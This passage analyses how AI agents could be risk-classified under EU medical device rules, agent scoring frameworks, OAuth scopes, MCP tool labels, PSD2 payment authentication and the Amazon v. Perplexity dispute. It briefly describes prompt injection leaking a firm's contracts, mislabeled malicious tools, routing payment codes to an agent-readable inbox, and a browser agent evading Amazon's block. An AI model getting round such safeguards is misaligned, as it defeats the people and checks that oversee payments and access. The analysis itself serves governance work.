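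In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider reform. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the new rule is meant to follow the IMDRF matrix and keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

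The draft puts medical software in class I by default, then lists exceptions for critical, serious and non-serious situations, which together cover every situation. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for medical technology companies, concludes that class I would be practically empty. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above.

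The exceptions also overlap. Software that drives management in a critical situation would be in class IIb, but software for a critical situation with a risk of causing death would be in class III. Many programs fit both descriptions, and under the regulation's general rule the stricter class applies.

The law firms Baker McKenzie and Covington were more optimistic and thought the change could put more software in class I. That could also reduce the reach of the AI Act, because its product route to high-risk status applies only to products that need an outside assessment. COCIR's reading fits the draft's wording better, although the Commission clearly intended something more lenient.

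COCIR also objects to the distinction between informing and driving. Because class depends on intended purpose, a manufacturer could describe software as "informing" doctors and get a lower class than a competitor with the same product. COCIR would instead consider whether a healthcare professional oversees the output:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
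| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR argues that authorities can assess oversight by checking whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. It says its approach is closer to newer IMDRF guidance (2025), which in COCIR's account gives more weight to practical control and less to the old labels.

COCIR's proposed rule would make autonomy part of the tier, which the Commission declines to do in its draft guidelines on the AI Act. But because a doctor's review could lower critical software from class III to class IIa, manufacturers would have a strong reason to claim that the review was real. COCIR says that oversight must be clinically meaningful and not merely formal, but its rule does not require this.

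The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's health committee had kept most of the Commission's proposal but made changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

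### An agent that orders medicine

Neither the IMDRF matrix nor Rule 11, old or new, has a separate class for agents built on language models. Al-Faruque reports that the Commission wants device law to remain the main safety law for medical AI. An agent would therefore get its class from its intended purpose, like any other medical software.

Suppose an agent checks the records of patients on a hospital ward for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version recommends an antibiotic, and a doctor decides whether to order it. Another version orders the antibiotic itself through the hospital's system. A pharmacist then prepares the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

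Sepsis is a critical situation. The version that makes recommendations seems to drive clinical management, which puts it in category III. The version that places orders seems to treat, which puts it in category IV. IMDRF counts software as treating when it connects to medicines or other means of providing therapy.

Both placements are open to dispute. One assessor could leave the ordering version in category III because a pharmacist and a nurse still have to act on the order before it affects the patient. Another could move the recommending version up to IV because the doctor will act on it within minutes. IMDRF's examples support the second assessor. One of them is software that analyses brain scans of stroke patients, which is in category IV although it only supplies information and doctors choose the treatment.

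So the matrix may separate the two versions by one category or not at all. Its columns measure how directly the output leads to treatment, and a recommendation that doctors nearly always follow can lead to treatment as directly as an order. When people used software only for advice, it made little difference who carried out the action.

| Scheme | Agent recommends, doctor orders | Agent places the order |
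|---|---|---|
| IMDRF matrix | Category III or IV | Category IV, perhaps III |
| Rule 11 today | Class III | Class III, on a sensible reading |
| Commission's draft | Class III | Class III |
| COCIR's proposal | Class IIa | Class III, or IIa if the pharmacist's check counts as oversight |

The current Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions and puts "all other software" in class I. Read literally, it arguably puts an agent that decides alone in class I, because the agent gives nobody any information. Regulators are unlikely to accept that argument, and the Commission's draft removes it by referring to an output used for treatment.

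EU device law covers some machines that act alone. Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it also makes the diagnosis and thereby largely determines the patient's care. The regulation's examples are automated defibrillators and closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment according to their own measurements. The rule would probably cover the sepsis agent if it were built into an infusion pump and controlled the dose, but it wouldn't obviously cover an agent that sends its order to a pharmacist.

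An agent that only typed in orders dictated by doctors might not be a medical device, because its purpose would be clerical. It could still harm a patient by entering 50 milligrams instead of 5.

The category also reflects little of what else the agent could do in the hospital's system. An agent whose login lets it place an order for one patient may also be able to cancel another patient's order. IMDRF gives software its own category even when the software is part of a larger system, and deals with information security separately, as a matter for manufacturers and users to consider. Two sepsis agents could therefore share a category even if one could open only a single ward's records and the other the whole hospital's.

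Al-Faruque reports that the Commission's reform would let a manufacturer and a notified body agree in advance on certain software changes to be made after sale, an approach the US regulator already uses. A hospital agent's manufacturer might agree on the tests a replacement model must pass, then install the model without a new assessment once it passes. Such an agreement should not cover giving the agent permission to place orders, because that would change the agent's purpose.

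### A similar matrix for the invoice and screening agents

The next matrix, which is an illustration and not part of IMDRF's framework, adapts the idea to office work. The rows replace the patient's condition with the harm a mistake could do, using the same money limits as the adapted car safety table. The columns show whether the agent informs, recommends or acts. For the same harm, an agent that acts alone always rates higher than one that informs or recommends.

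| Possible harm | Acts | Recommends | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: a loss above 100,000 euros, or someone's home or health | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Serious: a loss of up to 100,000 euros, or a lost job | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Minor: a loss of up to 2,000 euros, or an easily corrected mistake | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The firm still has 800,000 euros in the bank, and some of its bills may be very large.

| Agent | Position in the matrix | Tier |
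|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent A | Recommends payments of any size: critical | 3 |
| Invoice agent B, bills up to 500 euros | Acts, and could repeat an error on 100 bills: serious | 3 |
| Invoice agent B, larger bills | Recommends payments: critical | 3 |
| Invoice agent C | Acts at any amount: critical | 4 |
| Screening agent | Recommends applicants: serious | 2 |

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the matrix separates C from the other invoice agents, but it doesn't separate A from B. A daily ceiling of 2,000 euros would lower B's small payments to tier 2, but under IMDRF's highest-category rule, B as a whole would stay in tier 3 because of the large bills it passes to the accountant. A firm would do better to give B's two functions separate tiers, as Dayos did with its IT requests.

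The screening agent ranks lowest, the reverse of its position under the AI Act. This depends on how serious a lost job is considered. If an applicant could lose their home as a result, the agent would be in tier 3. The matrix also leaves out the number of people affected, so a biased ranking of 5,000 applicants gets the same tier as a biased ranking of five. And the provider could claim that a ranking merely informs the recruiter, which would put the agent in tier 1, so COCIR's complaint about wording applies here too.

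The scheme's most important omissions are the agent's access and the possibility of attack. Suppose an agent summarises a firm's inbox for the owner. It only informs, so it would be in tier 2 at most. But if its login can also send email, a prompt injection could make it leak the firm's contracts. An assessor could partly correct this by choosing the column according to what the login allows, as in the drone comparison, so that the summarising agent counts as one that acts.

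That correction still leaves out how easily an attacker can reach the agent. If C had the same payment limits as B, the two would be in the same tier, even though C is more exposed to attackers on the open web.

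## Scoring formulas made for agents

The medical matrix had only two factors, so it left out an agent's access. Formulas made for agents include many more factors, so their designers have to decide how to combine a dozen ratings into one tier. Of two formulas from July 2026, the TrustX framework sets the tier by the worst rating, while Recursive Governance adds weighted ratings together.

TrustX puts all four example agents in its top tier. Recursive Governance spreads them over three tiers, but a one-point change on one scale can move invoice agent B from the middle tier to the lowest.

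### Twelve TrustX dimensions

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, present a method from the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and chooses an autonomy level from 1 to 5, based on the five user roles that run from operator to observer. The tier then follows from these rules:

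- **Tier 1, low risk:** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2, medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift an agent that is on the border between low and medium.
- **Tier 3, high risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

The scores below are judgements based on the TrustX rubric, assuming that the payment API belongs to a bank or payment company, the invoice agents remember only the current session, and the screening agent reads from one system inside the firm. The screening agent gets the same scores as the paper's example of a decision support system.

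| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | A | B | C | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Decision scope | One specific task | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out transactions with full authority | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
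| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or third-party systems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole enterprise or the public | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
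| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Regulated data or the firm's most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | 17 | 24 | 30 | 17 |
| **Average** | | | 1.42 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.42 |
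| **Autonomy level** | | | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| **Tier** | | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Invoice agent A is in Tier 3, the top tier, only because it saves its drafts in another company's payment system, and any access to third-party systems scores 3. If the firm ran the payment system itself, A would drop to Tier 2. The same rule would put an agent in Tier 3 for looking up opening hours on a supplier's website. Almost any agent that works through a third-party interface will therefore be in the top tier, whatever it does.

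The screening agent also has only one score of 3, for handling regulated personal data. An assessor who considered job applications merely confidential would change that score to 2, which would put the agent in Tier 2.

Tier 3 controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may include board approval. A firm that followed the framework closely might therefore ask its board to approve an agent that can only save drafts.

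### An average that never matters

Liu and colleagues write that they keep the average because it helps to separate low from medium risk, but it can't do so under their own rules. An agent is in Tier 1 if every score is 1, in Tier 2 if the highest score is 2, even if the other eleven are all 1, and in Tier 3 if any score is 3. An average of 1.5 needs at least one score above 1, which already puts the agent above Tier 1.

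In the paper's examples, the average score has little effect on the tier. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent, and the three in Tier 2 have averages of 1.17, 1.17 and 1.25. Those averages alone would have put all three in Tier 1. None of the seven is in Tier 1. Even an assistant that answers questions from internal documents is in a higher tier, because it remembers the current session and may see confidential files. The autonomy level also has little effect, except at level 5. An agent with twelve scores of 1 needs approval for every action, so an assessor would rarely place it at level 3 or 4.

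One of the seven illustrations is hard to reconcile with the rubric. The "transaction" agent makes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, which is the score for agents that only read or advise. It also scores 1 for reversibility and for system reach. These scores put it in Tier 2, below a decision support system that can't make payments. Under the rubric, full authority to carry out transactions would score 3 and put the agent in Tier 3. Busy risk officers will probably depart from the rubric too, since its own designers differed from it by two points.

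The top tier is also too broad to show when an agent has gained new capabilities since it was approved, which the Responsible AI Institute considers a common problem. The institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* recommends reassessing an agent when its capabilities change rather than on fixed dates. Saxena explains why in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*. At several banks and payment networks, payment agents began by flagging anomalies for a person to act on. The firms then relaxed the confirmation rules, raised the limits and connected new APIs, each time for a sensible reason, but never reviewed the original approval.

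A firm that turned invoice agent A into B and then into C would repeat that history. TrustX would call for a new assessment after each change, and both would result in Tier 3, although the individual scores would show the change, with their total rising from 17 to 30.

### The Recursive Governance formula

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, start from the way banks manage the risks of statistical models, such as credit scorecards. They number their tiers in the opposite direction from TrustX, so Tier 1 is the highest. Their score is:

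R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool risk

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst financial or operational harm that a wrong or maliciously induced output could cause. Retrieving information scores 1, and making recommendations to a person with the authority to act on them scores 5. Direct write access to a trading or credit system, with no human confirmation, scores 10. The business line manager sets the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate signs it off.

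Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At level 4, the agent escalates exceptions and does routine work without review.

The tool risk score adds up points for each tool the agent declares. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads from an external API adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The total is capped at 20.

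The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score at least 75% of that maximum (28.5) are in Tier 1, those that score at least 40% (15.2) but less than 75% are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tool risk | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent A | 5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.4 | 3 (lowest) |
| Invoice agent B | 6 | 4 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 6 | 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 6 = 16.8 | 2 |
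| Invoice agent C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32.0 | 1 (highest) |
| Screening agent | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 | 3 (lowest) |

This ordering of the invoice agents is much more useful than putting all four in the same tier. But B's place depends on its impact score, which the benchmarks don't determine. B does more than recommend, so 5 seems too low, but its 500-euro limit keeps it far below 10. With an impact of 5, B would score 14.4 and fall in the lowest tier.

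The screening agent's score, like its user role, depends on where its task ends. If the task ends with the ranking rather than with the recruiter's decision, autonomy is 5 instead of 1. The score is then 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 15.2, which is exactly the cut-off for Tier 2. Neither score reflects what a rejected applicant loses, because impact covers only financial and operational harm.

The formula gives C a lower tool risk than B, although C can do far more, because it counts declared tools. C has one, a browser, while B has three narrow calls. C still reaches the top tier because an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5 already give 30 points. A browser agent with more moderate ratings would score too low.

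The formula also relies heavily on human approval. When a person approves every action, autonomy is 1 and the score can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so the agent is always in the lowest tier. If A's reviewer approves drafts without reading them, the realistic ratings are 10 for impact and 5 for autonomy, and the score rises from 4.4 to 31.4.

The tier affects which tests an agent must pass. Narayanan and Nagaraj require prompt injection tests for Tier 1, but only checks on the distribution of outputs for Tier 3. Invoice agent A could therefore be deployed without anyone testing how it handles a malicious email, although it reads email from strangers every day.

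One practical advantage of a formula is that software can calculate it. In the proposed design, a program scans an agent's configuration file whenever someone changes it, calculates the agent's tier, and registers the agent with that tier. Adding a payment tool could then raise the tier the same day.

### How much tool risk can change

Narayanan and Nagaraj cap tool risk to prevent what they call the dominance problem, in which many harmless tools can outweigh everything else when a formula adds up an agent's tools. Their example is an agent with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 that indexes documents through 60 read-only tools. An uncapped, unweighted sum would be 2 + 30 = 32. With the cap and the weights, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, and the agent stays in the lowest tier.

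They also show that tool risk alone can't lift an agent out of that tier, because it contributes at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, well below 15.2. But they claim more broadly in their abstract that the number of tools alone "can never lift an agent's tier", which is false for agents with moderate ratings elsewhere.

Consider an agent with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 4, which together give 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 points.

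| Tools | Tool risk | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that make irreversible changes | 10 | 9.6 + 4.0 = 13.6 | 3 (lowest) |
| The same two, plus ten that only read internal data | 15 | 9.6 + 6.0 = 15.6 | 2 |

Ten read-only tools have moved the agent up a tier. A developer could also lower the score by packaging several tools as one. If the developer combined three payment tools into a single "payments" tool, tool risk would fall from 15 to 5, and the agent would return to the lowest tier with the same abilities.

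In the paper's inventory of 17 invented agents, ten are in the top two tiers, and seven of those ten would be one tier lower without their tool-risk points. A collateral valuation agent, for instance, gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy and 3.2 from tools, for a total of 15.8, just above the cutoff for its tier.

### The worst rating or a weighted sum

Security officials have long used the worst-rating rule. Under FIPS 199, a US federal standard, an agency rates a computer system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the system's level (Clayton State University, *FIPS 199*). NIST (2004) describes this as a way to find the most important systems by the greatest impact a breach could have. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) applies the same rule to decisions about who may use a powerful model.

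Liu and colleagues choose it because they believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their decision support system averages only 1.42, so it would count as low-risk under an averaging rule even though it works with regulated medical or financial data.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can rank a system above one that does better on the most important dimension. For example, if that dimension carries 20% of the weight and higher scores are better, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else averages 0.8, which beats a system that scores 0.7 throughout. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that already meet the essential requirements, but not to decide whether they meet them.

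The worst-rating rule has an arithmetic problem too, because each added dimension gives a system another chance to score 3 and land in the top tier. If each dimension had a 10% chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, 27% of systems would reach the top tier with three dimensions and 72% would with twelve. Real ratings aren't independent, so the true figures would differ, but the share would still rise with more dimensions.

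Liu and colleagues expect critics to say their rule is too strict. They mention speech tools that Britain's health service introduced despite high-risk features, and reply that early warnings lead developers to build better safeguards. Warnings are less likely to prompt better safeguards when nearly every agent gets one.

A weighted sum keeps more of the differences between agents, but someone has to choose the weights. Narayanan and Nagaraj set theirs at 0.6 and 0.4 without deriving them from data, and they describe the cap of 20 as a design choice that a real institution would need to calibrate. *CORTEX* (2025), also a weighted sum, lets each organisation set the weights by expert judgement, so two firms could both follow the method and give identical agents different scores.

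Some formulas combine the approaches. *AURA* (2025) uses a weighted sum, partly so that raising any rating never lowers the total. It also calculates the variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread. An agent with a low average and a high variance has one or two serious risks among many small ones, and an assessor can look for the serious ones.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) scores each factor by its own rule. For data, only the most sensitive kind counts, because an agent that handles medical records doesn't become much riskier by also handling office memos. For powers such as running code and using the command line, the points are added, because having both is worse than having one. The formula multiplies the total when certain risks occur together, for example by 1.5 if an agent runs code and takes input from users. In a test on six agent profiles, these multipliers moved two into a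 higher band. This shows only that the multipliers affect the result. The weights are based on published guidance, internal attack tests and expert judgement, and have not been calibrated against actual harm.

The worst-rating rule would work better for the four example agents if fewer ratings could trigger the top tier by themselves. Paying out money irreversibly without approval is dangerous on its own, but connecting to another company's system usually isn't. If system reach scored 3 only where the agent could also do something irreversible, A would move down to Tier 2, while B and C would stay in Tier 3. A weighted sum could then rank the agents within each tier, so that the firm reviewed C before B.

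### Agreement between assessors

No known study has tested whether two assessors would give an agent the same tier under either formula. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective and that different users may get different results. Narayanan and Nagaraj report only a simulation, in which one agent's failure blocks exactly the six agents that depend on it. The simulation shows that their software follows its rules, but it does not test whether the impact scores are right.

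Studies of similar scoring methods suggest how closely TrustX assessors might agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one point on 96.7%. Under TrustX, a one-point difference, such as a 2 instead of a 3, can change the tier.

The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that were described in documents but that they could not confirm by inspection. An assessor would face the same uncertainty about B's 500-euro limit if a firm showed them the written policy but not the payment software.

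*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme that rates how mature an agent is, shows that two assessments can agree on most ratings but still reach different overall levels. In 22 pairs of assessments, different panels of judges used different evidence. Where both panels gave a rating, they agreed exactly 84% of the time, but the overall level matched in only 11 pairs. In eight other cases, different panels used the same evidence, and the level matched every time. That sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from collecting different evidence.

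The most encouraging result is for a formula from OWASP, a software security organisation, that rates the severity of threats to agents. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people applied it to threats against a payment protocol for agents. They filled in 21 detailed factors, from which the researchers derived a severity band. This matched the original assessor's band in 111 of 120 ratings. The two July formulas might do worse, because narrow factual questions about one threat are easier to answer consistently than a question about an agent's "blast radius".

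Under TrustX, whether assessors agree on an agent's tier would also depend on how many high scores the agent has. C scores 3 on seven dimensions and has the highest autonomy level, so an assessor would have to disagree about all of these to put it in a lower tier. A and the screening agent each have one 3, so a single disagreement would be enough to lower their tier.

### Comparing scores with real incidents

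No published study appears to have checked either formula against real incidents. Liu and colleagues used incidents to list additional risks for coding assistants, but those risks don't affect the tier, and they didn't score the agents involved in the incidents. The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* (2026), a programme whose founding members include U.S. Bank and NatWest, plans to test agents under realistic and hostile conditions before banks deploy them, but it has announced no results.

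Scoring only agents with known incidents would be a weak test of a scoring formula. TrustX would pass easily because it puts almost every agent that works through outside systems in its top tier, including those that never cause trouble. A useful test also needs agents without incidents, but most of those are missing from public records.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns against calculating rates from its own data because the counts depend on who publishes. Browser agents account for 41.2% of its records and coding agents for 17.6%, but a single research site supplies the largest block of records, and companies seldom report attacks that their safeguards stopped. The figures therefore can't show that browser agents fail more often than coding agents.

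A large bank could run a better test on its own systems. It could score every agent before launch, seal the scores, and compare them a year later with the wrong payments, data leaks and near misses in its logs. The scores would need to stay sealed because a team that knows an agent is in the top tier will watch it more closely and find more mistakes. The bank would also have to allow for the stricter controls on high-tier agents, since a high-risk agent with good safeguards might have a cleaner record than a low-risk one with none.

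## Permissions set by the owner of the interface

Banks, email services and shops already sort requests by risk, and their software applies these categories whenever a program requests access to a mailbox or a customer tries to send money. They decide what an AI agent may do without waiting for an assessor to score it.

Invoice agents A and B are subject to these checks because they work through APIs. Invoice agent C avoids most of them because it uses a browser and its user's ordinary login. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over what a website can do about agents like C.

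### Google's three classes of permission

A program that uses someone's Gmail account through Google's API must request specific permissions, called scopes, which the user must approve. Google sorts these scopes into three classes in its developer documentation.

| Class | Examples in Gmail | What Google requires before a public launch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | Editing the labels that sort email | No review of the permission itself |
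| Sensitive | Sending email | A review of the app and its reasons for needing the permission |
| Restricted | Reading, drafting or changing email | A stricter review, plus a yearly security assessment by an outside assessor if the data passes through the developer's servers |

Google puts sending email in a lower class than reading it because its classes mainly protect the privacy of the mailbox's owner. A program that can only send email can't leak old contracts, but it could send false bank details to a thousand customers. IMDA takes the opposite view and wants a person to approve an agent's messages to outsiders.

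Invoice agents A and B both read the firm's email, so both need a restricted permission. Google's permission classes can't distinguish between them because the payments take place in another company's system. A screening agent that reads applications from an inbox would need the same permission.

A company that sold B to the public would probably need the yearly assessment, because B sends the text of emails to a model on a server. But Google doesn't review apps that an organisation builds for its own staff on Google Workspace, the business version of its services. If the firm built B itself, B could read the same emails without any outside check.

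### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

Tools that connect to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are hosted on a server, which may belong to the service's owner, the firm using the agent or an unrelated third party. Since March 2025, the specification has let the server's operator attach four labels to each tool.

| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
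| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and doesn't only add to them | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside systems, as a web search does | True |

The defaults are cautious. An agent's software can use the labels to determine when to ask for approval. For example, it can run read-only tools without approval and require approval before running destructive ones.

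However, the specification calls the labels hints and requires software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The person who runs the server writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them against what the tool does. A criminal could label a tool read-only when it actually forwards the firm's email to a stranger, and an agent that runs every tool labeled read-only without asking would run it.

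Honest labels also describe payments badly. A payment adds an entry to the bank's records and overwrites nothing, so a developer could reasonably label B's payment tool non-destructive, even though the firm may never get the money back. Each label also covers a whole tool, so a payment of 20 euros gets the same label as one of 20,000.

A's tool for saving drafts would be non-destructive under any interpretation. B's payment tool would count as idempotent only if the payment software rejected bills the firm had already paid. C would need the most cautious value for all four labels, because a click in a browser can do almost anything. Software that asked before every destructive call would then ask C's owner about every click, and the owner would soon turn the questions off.

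### Payments that need a person

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, Directive (EU) 2015/2366, requires "strong customer authentication" when a customer logs in to an account online or starts an electronic payment. The customer has to supply two of three things: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for one amount and one payee, so it fails if a fraudster changes either.

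Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets banks and other payment companies skip this step in certain cases. The ones most relevant to paying bills are:

| Case | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small online payment | 30 euros each, until the payments since the last authentication reach either 100 euros in total or five in a row, depending on which the bank counts |
| Low fraud risk | 100, 250 or 500 euros, depending on the payment company's fraud rate |
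| Payee on the customer's trusted list | No set amount |
| Series of identical payments to one payee | No set amount after the first |
| Secure payment process for businesses only | No set amount, if the national authority accepts the security |

B's 500-euro limit happens to match the highest limit for low-risk payments. For bank transfers, a payment company can use that limit only if fraud is at most 0.005% of the value it handles, or five cents in every 1,000 euros. It must also check each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending. The exemptions are optional, so a bank could still demand authentication for a 20-euro bill.

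Invoice agent A easily meets these rules because a person authenticates every payment. But the regulation also allows one authentication for a whole batch, tied to the total amount and the list of payees, so A's reviewer could use one fingerprint scan to release forty draft payments without reading any of them.

B would most likely rely on the exemption for business payment processes or on a list of trusted suppliers. The list is a good defence against forged bills. If a fraudster emails new bank details, that account won't be on the list, and adding it requires authentication, which gives the accountant a chance to phone the supplier.

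The rules also restrict C, even though its owner set no limits. When C tries to send a large transfer from the bank's website, the bank asks the accountant to approve it on a phone. C is therefore less autonomous than its owner intended, unless an exemption applies or the owner has given C the means to approve payments. An owner tired of interruptions might well do that, for instance by having the codes sent to an inbox C can read.

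The directive gives banks a reason to use the exemptions carefully. If a bank skips strong authentication and someone makes an unauthorised payment, the customer normally doesn't bear the loss, although business customers can agree to different terms. It's less clear who bears the loss when B pays a forged bill. The firm chose to let B make payments, so the bank would probably argue that the firm had authorised this one.

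### Signed records of what the customer allowed

Agent payment protocols are meant to settle such arguments by recording what the customer agreed to. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as published in September 2025, the record is a "mandate", a digitally signed statement that nobody can alter without detection. If the customer is present, they sign a mandate for the exact goods and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign one that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Another mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. Like China's three classes of decision, the protocol separates purchases that a person approves from those the agent may make alone.

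The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the same month, puts the limits in a payment token. The agent gets a token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time, and never handles the customer's card number.

Both protocols are for shopping, but a firm could apply the same ideas to bills. A's reviewer would sign for each exact payment. B would hold a standing mandate for known suppliers up to 500 euros and request a new signature for anything above that. C's owner would have to either write down a limit or sign a document that let an agent spend everything in the account, which might make the owner reconsider.

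A mandate can't show that the agent understood what it was paying for. A forged bill for 499 euros from a known supplier's hacked email account could satisfy every condition in B's mandate. In Europe, a signature given in advance also doesn't replace strong authentication, which for an online payment has to be tied to a specific amount and payee. The bank would still need one of the exemptions.

### When the agent uses its user's login

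*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, from the technology blog Educated Guesswork, explains how a browser agent gets past controls meant for programs. The agent shares the browser's passwords and its cookies, the small pieces of data that keep someone logged in. To the website it is "basically the user", so it can act without the site offering an API or giving permission.

| Control | Agents A and B, through APIs | Agent C, through a browser |
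|---|---|---|
| Google's permission classes | Restricted permission to read email | None: C can also send and delete email and change the mailbox's settings |
| MCP labels | A separate set for each narrow tool | One set for the browser, whatever page is open |
| Payment authentication | Every payment for A; for B, those without an exemption | The same as for the user |

The payment check still works for C because the bank attaches it to the transfer, whatever software filled in the form. Google's classes apply to access through the API, so they have no effect on an agent that doesn't use it. An owner worried about browser agents would therefore do better to protect specific actions. For example, an email service could ask for a fingerprint before turning on automatic forwarding, whether a person or an agent clicked the button.

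### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Most websites protect individual actions less thoroughly than a bank does, so they may want to know which visitors are agents and turn some away. Amazon has tried to do both in its dispute with Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things.

According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon also objected in the letter that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself) that would have let Amazon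 recognise and block the agent.

Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It could cite a 2016 Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling in a case between Facebook and the company Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their logins with that company.

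Amazon objects to Comet mainly on security grounds. Kaba's letter says that Amazon has to know which visitors are agents in order to monitor them, and cites reports that attackers could take over Comet through prompt injection. The letter also argues that Comet gives customers worse service, since it may miss the best price or fail to add an item to a delivery already on its way. According to the complaint quoted by RetailWire, Amazon also needs to detect automated visitors so it can leave them out of advertisers' bills, because advertisers pay only when people see their ads.

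Perplexity replied that the customer is the one using Amazon and that its own computers never contact Amazon's. It also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Educated Guesswork supports much of Perplexity's case. Websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so nearly every browser imitates others, and Chrome's own identification string contains the names of older rivals. Posing as Chrome is therefore less sinister than it sounds. The blog accepts that prompt injection is a serious and unsolved problem, but says ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage and questions whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that fix them badly. People who install Comet have also chosen its shopping experience over that of Amazon's own pages.

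That last reply seems right, but the one about security is weaker. Exploiting a browser flaw usually takes skill, whereas anyone who can write a product description can attempt a prompt injection. The shop then has to deal with the disputed orders.

### What the courts decided

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later.

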